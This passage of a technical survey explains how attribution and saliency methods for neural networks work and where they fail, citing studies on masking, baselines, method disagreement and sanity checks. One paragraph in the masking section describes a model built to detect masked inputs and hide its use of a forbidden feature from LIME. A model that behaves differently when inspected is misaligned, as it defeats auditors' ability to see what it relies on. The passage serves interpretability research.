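The size of a sliding grey square causes a similar problem. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a tennis ball on a black background and moved a square patch across it. With a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because they never hid enough of the ball to change the prediction. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. RISE's random shifts blur the edges of its cells but don't change their size. Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps for images with objects of different sizes.

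### Fill colour and unfamiliar images

Masking replaces part of the image with something else, and the score measures the effect of that replacement. By default, LIME fills a masked superpixel with its own average colour. If a patch of sky is a perfectly even blue, masking it changes nothing and it gets a coefficient of zero, however much the model relies on blue sky. A black fill has the same problem with black patches.

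Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is exactly the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and the fill. With a black fill, this is gradient times input, summed over the superpixel.

A fill colour that looks neutral to a person may still affect the model's output. The colour-counting network's images had a very dark grey background, with a value of 20 in each colour channel. Maps made by covering regions with that grey passed the test, but maps made with pure black failed.

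Trained classifiers rarely receive images with half their patches blanked out, so their outputs on such images may reflect the masking as much as the missing content. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might label an oval region of a photograph as a balloon when it appears on a plain background. Smooth masks avoid sharp edges but still leave dark blotches over about half the image. The score correctly measures how the model responds to these masked images, but it may be a poor guide to how the model responds to ordinary ones.

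Someone could also exploit this to deceive, by building a model that uses a forbidden feature on real inputs but detects masked inputs and ignores that feature on them. LIME's explanation would then not reveal that the model uses the feature.

### Tables of data

LIME has no obvious way to remove a value such as an income from a table. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the standard version instead divides each column into four ranges with equal numbers of people, then creates artificial people by picking a range at random for each column and drawing a value from it. The surrogate receives only one number per column, which is 1 if the value is in the same range as the real person's and 0 if it isn't.

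The coefficient is again a difference between averages, this time the average output when a value stays in its range minus the average output when it moves to another range. It can be zero even for a feature the model uses. Suppose a model's output is income, and the artificial incomes in the four ranges average 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000. For someone in the third range, the average output is 30,000 both inside and outside the range, so the coefficient is zero. It would be negative for someone just below the range and positive for someone just above it, even though the model treats every extra unit of income the same way.

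LIME also samples each column independently, so it can combine a small child's height with an adult's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even strong correlations in the data are absent from the artificial sample.

The kernel width can also reduce the coefficient of a feature the model uses to zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified version of LIME with ten features and the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the unused features. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was also zero. The kernel width shifts the centre of the weighted sample. When that centre falls in the middle of a feature's range, the averages inside and outside the range are equal, so the feature's coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size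 of the coefficients, since x₁ and x₂ affect this model equally strongly.

### Noise and cost

LIME and RISE mask the image at random, so two runs on the same image can give different maps. If the class probability varies across masked copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a LIME coefficient from 1,000 equally weighted copies is typically off by about 0.013. Two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 can easily swap ranks between runs. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

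RISE's formula adds some noise to the scores. If a model outputs 0.9 for every image, every pixel should score 0.9. But the formula divides by the expected total of a pixel's mask values instead of the actual total, so a pixel that was visible more often than expected scores higher. With 4,000 on-or-off masks, the typical deviation is 1.6%. Dividing by each pixel's actual total would remove the deviation in this example.

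Bansal and colleagues measured such variation on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines which masks LIME draws, often changed its maps. They also scored the maps with a test that restores pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability. The average score varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed.

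The seed matters much more for a single map than that ratio suggests, because the ratio compares averages over all the photographs. Random errors in 1,735 separate maps largely cancel in the average, shrinking by a factor of about 42 if they are independent, whereas changing the number of superpixels affects all the maps at once. The small spread that Petsiuk and colleagues report for RISE needs the same caution, because it also describes an average over a whole dataset. Over three runs with VGG16, the highest-scoring pixel was on the right object in 87.33% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points.

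Theoretical bounds are of little use in choosing the number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients stabilize with enough copies, but their bound contains a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the standard kernel width. The bound in *GLIME* (2023) grows exponentially with the number of superpixels. Both bounds give a sufficient number of copies, not a necessary one, and LIME is usually fairly stable with far fewer. A practical check is to run the method several times and see which parts keep their rank.

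Running the model on more copies takes more time. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass, while LIME runs the model 1,000 times and RISE runs it 4,000 to 8,000 times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, but under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop.

For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui tried a substitute for LIME that takes less computation. They averaged the gradient at 20 points between the masked image and the original, multiplied it by the difference between the two images and added up the results within each superpixel. For a small network with one hidden layer, the five highest-scoring superpixels were almost always the same as LIME's. For InceptionV3, they measured overlap by dividing the number of superpixels in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap was only 0.35,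 compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

### A definite question about removal

Because LIME and RISE use only a model's inputs and outputs, they work on a random forest, a network with an unusual design, or a model that can be reached only through a company's interface. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to an image-captioning model by using the probability of the next word as the score. Two networks that compute the same function get the same importance scores, apart from sampling noise.

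The scores also have a clear meaning, as long as the user reports the parts, the fill, the sampling scheme and the weights. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of altered inputs as part of the definition of these methods. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. This means the cow score was higher on average when the black sheep was visible. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the map.

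LIME also does well on some models simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, using at most ten features for any one review. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. A method that removed features one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single feature often changed nothing. For a linear or additive model whose output is the sum of two functions, each LIME coefficient is the sum of the coefficients for those functions. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that this also holds for text.

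Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that such results don't carry over to every model. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies, which would expose the poor fit in the toy network. Even a surrogate that fits well leaves out anything that the chosen parts can't express. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone belongs to the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the prediction.

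## Scores that add up, and why methods disagree

There are no known correct scores to compare a real network's attributions with. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a strange model or from the side effects of altering the input. They therefore listed properties that any reasonable method should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

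### The axioms

Let F be the model, x the input and x′ the baseline.

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy, a second form of sensitivity: a feature that F doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
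- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Completeness makes the size of a score meaningful, because each score is a part of the change in the output. It also implies sensitivity, because if only one feature changes, its score must equal the whole change in the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity is useful for ensembles, in which several models vote.

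The plain gradient fails sensitivity when the input is saturated. DeepLIFT passes that test but fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks subtract the 1 in different places, but their outputs are always equal. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. This contradicts a table by Sarpong and Commey that lists the Rescale rule as implementation invariant. LRP gives the same two pairs of scores if it divides the bias's share among the inputs. If the bias keeps its share, LRP's basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks, but these add up to 2 instead of 1.

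*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends implementation invariance on the grounds that scores might otherwise carry information about the architecture. That is a good reason if the question is how the output depends on the input, but someone studying how a particular network computes its output might want that information.

### Integrated gradients

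Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to satisfy all five axioms. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

- IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a photograph and a black baseline, this means computing the gradient for a series of increasingly bright copies of the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 copies for the scores to add up to within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum.

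The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to the input x = 2, and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Because the scores are complete, we can meaningfully add them up over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

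Any path that leads steadily from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line, gives scores that satisfy all five axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also do this, and Shapley values are such an average.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, arrived at Shapley values from the direction of LIME. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three older methods all describe a prediction with a formula of the same form:

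- g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is its score, and m is the number of features. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), requires three properties. The scores and φ₀ must add up to the output, and a missing feature must score zero. The third property, consistency, concerns two models: if a feature adds at least as much to every combination of the other features in the second model as in the first, its score must not be lower in the second. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three:

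- φᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

Calculating the scores exactly requires computing v for all 2ᵐ sets. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of masks, using the same regression as LIME with different weights. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The surrogate must also match the model exactly when all the features are present and when none are.

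SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. SHAP gives each input ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

A second function, x₁x₂/3, shows why the methods disagree. It has the same output as the minimum whenever each input is at either its baseline or its full value. SHAP uses only those four outputs, so it again gives ½ and ½. Integrated gradients gave 1 and 0 for the minimum but gives ½ and ½ here, because it also depends on how the function behaves between the baseline and the full values.

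Lundberg and Lee's theorem leaves the choice of v open. They define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S, but usually approximate it by treating the features as independent. The choice of v affects the scores, as in the earlier example, where body mass index scored zero or positive depending on how the researchers filled in absent features. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of at least four definitions of v that disagree even on simple examples.

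### The baseline decides what can get credit

Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that equals its baseline always scores zero. Suppose a model detects darkness by computing 1 − x from a pixel's brightness x. A black pixel gives an output of 1, but its score is 0 against a black baseline and 1 against a white one. SHAP has the same problem. For a linear model with independent features, it scores each feature as the weight times the feature's difference from its average, so an applicant with an average income gets zero for income however large the weight.

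Both scores for the black pixel are correct comparisons, but a user who sees only the map may conclude that the model ignores black areas. A grey baseline creates the same problem for grey pixels. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images can give a black pixel credit, but its score then depends on the collection of images. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reversed the sign of most features' scores.

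Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should also produce an output near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself. This isn't sufficient, because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. The researchers therefore want a baseline with no signal, and a black image and random noise both meet this condition.

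### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions change when only the encoding of the image changes. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To cancel this shift, m, they subtracted w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w is the unit's weights. The two networks have the same weights, and for every digit they have the same gradients and output.

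The gradient maps were identical, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all changed. The integrated gradients maps stayed the same when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which shifted with the inputs.

If the first network computes 2x, where x is the pixel's value, a pixel with brightness 0.25 gives an output of 0.5. The second encoding subtracts 1, so the same pixel becomes −0.75, and the second network computes 2x + 2 to give the same output. Gradient times input is 0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second. Each score is the pixel's output minus the output for an input of 0, which means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

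Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the images by a hand-drawn cat, processed so that it would appear in the gradient times input map for one digit. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from LRP, and from integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

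They describe these results as incorrect attributions. That is too harsh for integrated gradients, whose scores don't change if the user shifts the baseline together with the images. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists a property of this kind as another axiom, affine scale invariance. The criticism applies better to gradient times input and basic LRP, whose baseline is fixed at zero. It is also a practical warning, because many programs use zero as the default baseline, and what zero looks like depends on how someone prepared the data. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but might miss the same manipulation in an audio or language model.

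### One function, ten methods

The saturated network from the discussion of DeepLIFT is a good test for comparing all these methods. Here it has a third input, which it ignores:

- f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. If zero stands for absence, the output falls to 0 only when both x₁ and x₂ are absent.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
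| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear fit to random masks, unweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear fit with LIME's standard weights for images | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| RISE, each input kept half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The gradient, basic LRP and removing one input all give scores of zero because the input is saturated. Basic LRP passes the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula, which acts as a bias. An engineer needs the gradient and the removal scores to decide whether the system can tolerate a small error or the loss of one sensor.

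The scores of 0.5 divide the difference between this output and the output at zero. In integrated gradients, the slope for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. In SHAP, whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is first in half of the orders. In the unweighted fit, the score for x₁ is the average output when x₁ is kept, which is 1, minus the average when it is masked, which is 0.5.

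These four methods agree here only by coincidence. If the output were 1 only when all three inputs were present, SHAP would give each input ⅓, while the unweighted fit would give each ¼, so its scores would no longer add up to the output. Even for the original function, LIME's standard weights change the scores and give x₃ a small negative score, although the output doesn't depend on x₃.

RISE gives every irrelevant input the average output over all masks, so x₃ gets 0.75. This score correctly describes the masked outputs but violates the dummy axiom, so it will mislead a reader who takes it as x₃'s share of the credit.

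### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such conflicts arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, and looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what signs.

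The researchers turned these criteria into measures and compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used a collection of news articles, a set of photographs and two tables of data, one of which came from COMPAS, a system that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single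 pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The COMPAS data have only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. The methods' relatively high scores for top-five overlap are therefore weak evidence that they agree.

In a second study, 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of cases, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When the explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

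The researchers also asked how participants resolved conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered conflicts, seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's summary reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is only 12 people.

### Different neighbourhoods

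Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain these patterns by treating eight methods as versions of one procedure, which fits a linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model matches the network's outputs or its slopes.

| How the method alters the input | Methods |
|---|---|
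| Adds random noise | SmoothGrad; C-LIME, a variant of LIME; the plain gradient, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Scales all the features towards zero together | Integrated gradients; gradient times input, if the scaling is very slight |
| Switches features off | LIME, Kernel SHAP, removal of one feature at a time |

SmoothGrad, for example, produces the single set of slopes with the smallest average squared difference from the network's slopes over the noisy copies. DeepLIFT doesn't fit this scheme.

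Han and colleagues proved that an explanation which is accurate in one neighbourhood always fails in some other neighbourhood, unless a linear model can describe the whole network. The function in the worked example illustrates this. The gradient's linear model predicts 1 everywhere, which is exactly right near (1, 1, 1) but wrong by 1 at the baseline. The unweighted fit, 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, is off by 0.25 on every masked copy, including the one with nothing masked.

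Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is linear. In a test on a linear regression of life expectancy, gradients and SmoothGrad returned the weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other methods returned each weight multiplied by its feature. For continuous data, they therefore prefer gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input. They consider methods that switch features off unreliable for such data, even after a similar modification. But a weight and a weight times its feature measure different things, as the earlier example of the two investments showed, so the criterion can settle the choice only for someone who already wants the weights.

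Their other experiment supports the idea of neighbourhoods more directly. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that scale features or switch them off did best, but when they added noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it. This can reduce disagreement, but it changes the model being explained. Two methods can also agree on a ranking that doesn't answer the user's question.

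### Would it be enough to report the choices?

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which defines what the output is when a feature is absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs
- the conservation rule, which determines what a backward method passes from layer to layer

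Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if researchers made the same choices for both. Before reporting a conflict, researchers should check that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare the value functions and baselines, and measure the sampling error. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for published studies, which includes these choices, the random seeds and any processing of the map before display.

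This would clear up many conflicts. For example, readers would see no contradiction between a score of 0 and a score of 0.5 if they knew that the first came from removing a single input and the second from a path starting at zero. It would also have shown that the baseline changed in the constant-shift test.

But a fully specified score may still reveal little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much users learn about a function from an explanation beyond what they learn from the prediction. It finds that common methods aren't informative unless users can assume that the function is simple or robust. In the worked example, a gradient of zero is correct, but it doesn't show that the output falls to 0 when both inputs are missing. Separate theorems limit what users can infer from methods that are both complete and linear.

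Attributions can also depend on chance in training, and reporting doesn't remove that effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied rankings of features for a whole model, such as those made by averaging the size of SHAP scores over many people. If two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well. In their example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, and retraining it with a different random seed can reverse which of the two ranks first, even with the same data and attribution method. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

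They proved that no method can avoid this. Suppose two equally good models differ in which of two features they rely on more. A faithful ranking must differ between the models, and a stable one must be the same for both, so a method that always ranks one feature above the other can't be both faithful and stable. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. In their tests, this reduced reversals to below 1%. The average describes what such models tend to rely on, which suits a researcher studying credit risk, but a lender who has to explain a refusal instead needs to know what the one model that made the decision relied on.

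## Does the map depend on the trained model?

Researchers can't compare a map with the correct scores, but they can find out whether it depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, destroyed the learning and computed the maps again. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training stores what a network has learned in its weights.
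2. A map that explains what the network learned must therefore change when random numbers replace those weights.
3. The maps from some popular methods hardly change.

Those methods therefore can't explain what the network learned. But a map that does change may still be wrong.

### The two tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. Randomising a single layer and leaving the others trained gave similar results. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

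In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the small networks until the networks matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could only memorise these labels, and on new images they did no better than chance. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't explain the relationship between images and labels.

They measured similarity with rank correlations, with and without the signs of the scores, and with two measures designed for images. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two pictures.

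They also tested guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient, except that each ReLU passes a value back only if the unit is on and the value is positive. If the cat logit is h₁ − h₂ and both units are on, the gradient passes back 1 and −1, but guided backpropagation passes back 1 and 0. Grad-CAM is a form of class activation mapping. It multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average slope of the class logit with respect to that channel, adds up the results and keeps the positive part.

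| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed the first test. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail.

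Two details weaken these verdicts a little. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own version, guided backpropagation's maps were still insensitive to randomising the last layer, which determines the class scores.

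### Maps that keep the shape of the input

Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply a slope by a factor that doesn't depend on the weights: the input, or its difference from the baseline. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (value 0), the rest are white, and the baseline is black. The black pixels then score 0 for any network. If we multiply this image by two unrelated sets of random slopes, the rank correlation between the two maps is about 0.98 for absolute values and about 0 for signed values.

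Adebayo and colleagues saw this pattern in Inception. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several more steps. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the signs are kept. This defends the scores fairly, but it doesn't help someone looking at a heatmap without signs.

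Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplier from integrated gradients. For Inception, this cut the SSIM between the original and randomised maps by almost half, and the maps looked random once three layers had been randomised.

Their results for text were different. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and integrated gradients was sensitive to random weights with or without the multiplier. The numbers that represent a word have no visible shape, and the researchers suggest that adding up the scores for each word cancels positive against negative and removes any trace of the input. They averaged over only ten examples, but the result is a good reason not to apply the image results to text without a new test.

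### Edges without training

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, so its output can't explain one. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline could take either image as confirmation.

They traced part of the resemblance to the small filters that a convolutional network slides across the image. In a network with a single filter, a pixel's slope depends only on which nearby units are on. In an even area these units are all in the same state, so the slopes are equal, but near an edge their states differ, so the slopes can vary.

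For example, suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. For each neighbouring pair, a filter computes the right pixel minus twice the left one, and the network passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Only the pair at the edge gives a positive result, so the slopes of the output with respect to the six pixels are 0, 0, −2, 1, 0 and 0. The map marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter. So the plain gradient, which passes the tests on large networks, can act as an edge detector in a very simple one.

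### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image if the network has one convolutional layer with many random filters. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A unit is on only if its filter gives a positive total for the patch of image it covers. The filters of the active units therefore all point partly in the direction of the patch.
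2. When we add up many such filters, their other components cancel. For a patch of two pixels with values 3 and 4, the sum points roughly along (3, 4).
3. The plain gradient first multiplies each filter by the weight from its unit to the logit. In a random network, half of these weights are negative, so the sum cancels out and leaves noise.
4. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. The remaining filters all count positively, so their sum resembles the patch, and the patches together form the image.

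Choosing another class only selects a different random half of the filters, which add up to the same picture.

Small filters make the image easy to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3-by-3-pixel filters are enough to approximate it. A random fully connected network, where every unit receives the whole image, produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional one did with 64 filters.

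Because trained filters aren't random, some patches, such as those without edges, activate few of them, and the guided backpropagation map shows only part of the image. The map therefore contains some information about training, but not much about the class. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG16's trained convolutional layers and randomised its fully connected ones, the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

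### Why many LRP rules give every class the same map

Sixt and colleagues found a similar fault in many versions of LRP, with a different cause. Under the positive-only rule, each unit passes back non-negative shares of its relevance. The shares for one layer form a matrix, and passing relevance back through several layers multiplies these matrices together. The matrices depend on the image and the weights, but not on which class we are explaining.

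Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 0.8 of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 0.2 to the second, while the second passes 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. We start with all the relevance on the first unit of the top layer to explain "cat", and on the second to explain "dog".

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
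| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.670, 0.330 | 0.660, 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.667, 0.333 |

After ten layers, the two explanations are the same to three decimal places. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. The columns of the product span a cone, and each further matrix mixes them in non-negative amounts, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows toward a single direction. The last layer can then change the overall size of the scores but not their pattern, and heatmap programs usually rescale the scores anyway.

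To measure this convergence in real networks, they started the backward pass from two lists of random numbers and compared the results. On VGG16 and ResNet50, nearly all the modified backward methods they tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. These included deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule with its most common setting (α = 2 and β = 1 when the rule is written with a minus sign before β). The positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

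The basic LRP rule doesn't converge, because in a ReLU network it is equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT doesn't converge either, but for a different reason. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight moves part of the contribution from one group to the other, and this mixing prevents convergence. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

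A common combination uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones, but this only partly solves the problem. With this combination, randomising VGG16's weights changed how strongly the map highlighted each region, but not the finer details within it. ResNet50 has only one fully connected layer, and its maps still converged.

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because it multiplies by the signed weights before removing negative values. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory with weaker assumptions that also covers guided backpropagation.

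Sixt and colleagues think the fault went unnoticed partly because the standard test images contain one object each, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They accept that the fault may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are enough and there is no competing evidence.

### Does the task decide the result?

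Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the correct map may be the same for a trained and a random network. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so both networks might respond to it. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the saliency method.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they paired photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained ResNet18 to label only the object from a chosen group, which it did with 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the part that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed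 from those for a random network. They conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, which may be the wrong word, since Adebayo and colleagues changed the weights directly and kept the image fixed. Yona and Greenfeld do show that a failure on one task may not carry over to another, and that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but not that it explains the choice between classes. They compared different networks on the same image, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes within one network. A network trained to ignore baboons may have filters that respond less to them, and guided backpropagation could reflect that while still giving every class the same map.

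### What random weights leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, give a more technical critique in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly on the randomisation test but much better than the gradient on a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures the drop in the class probability.

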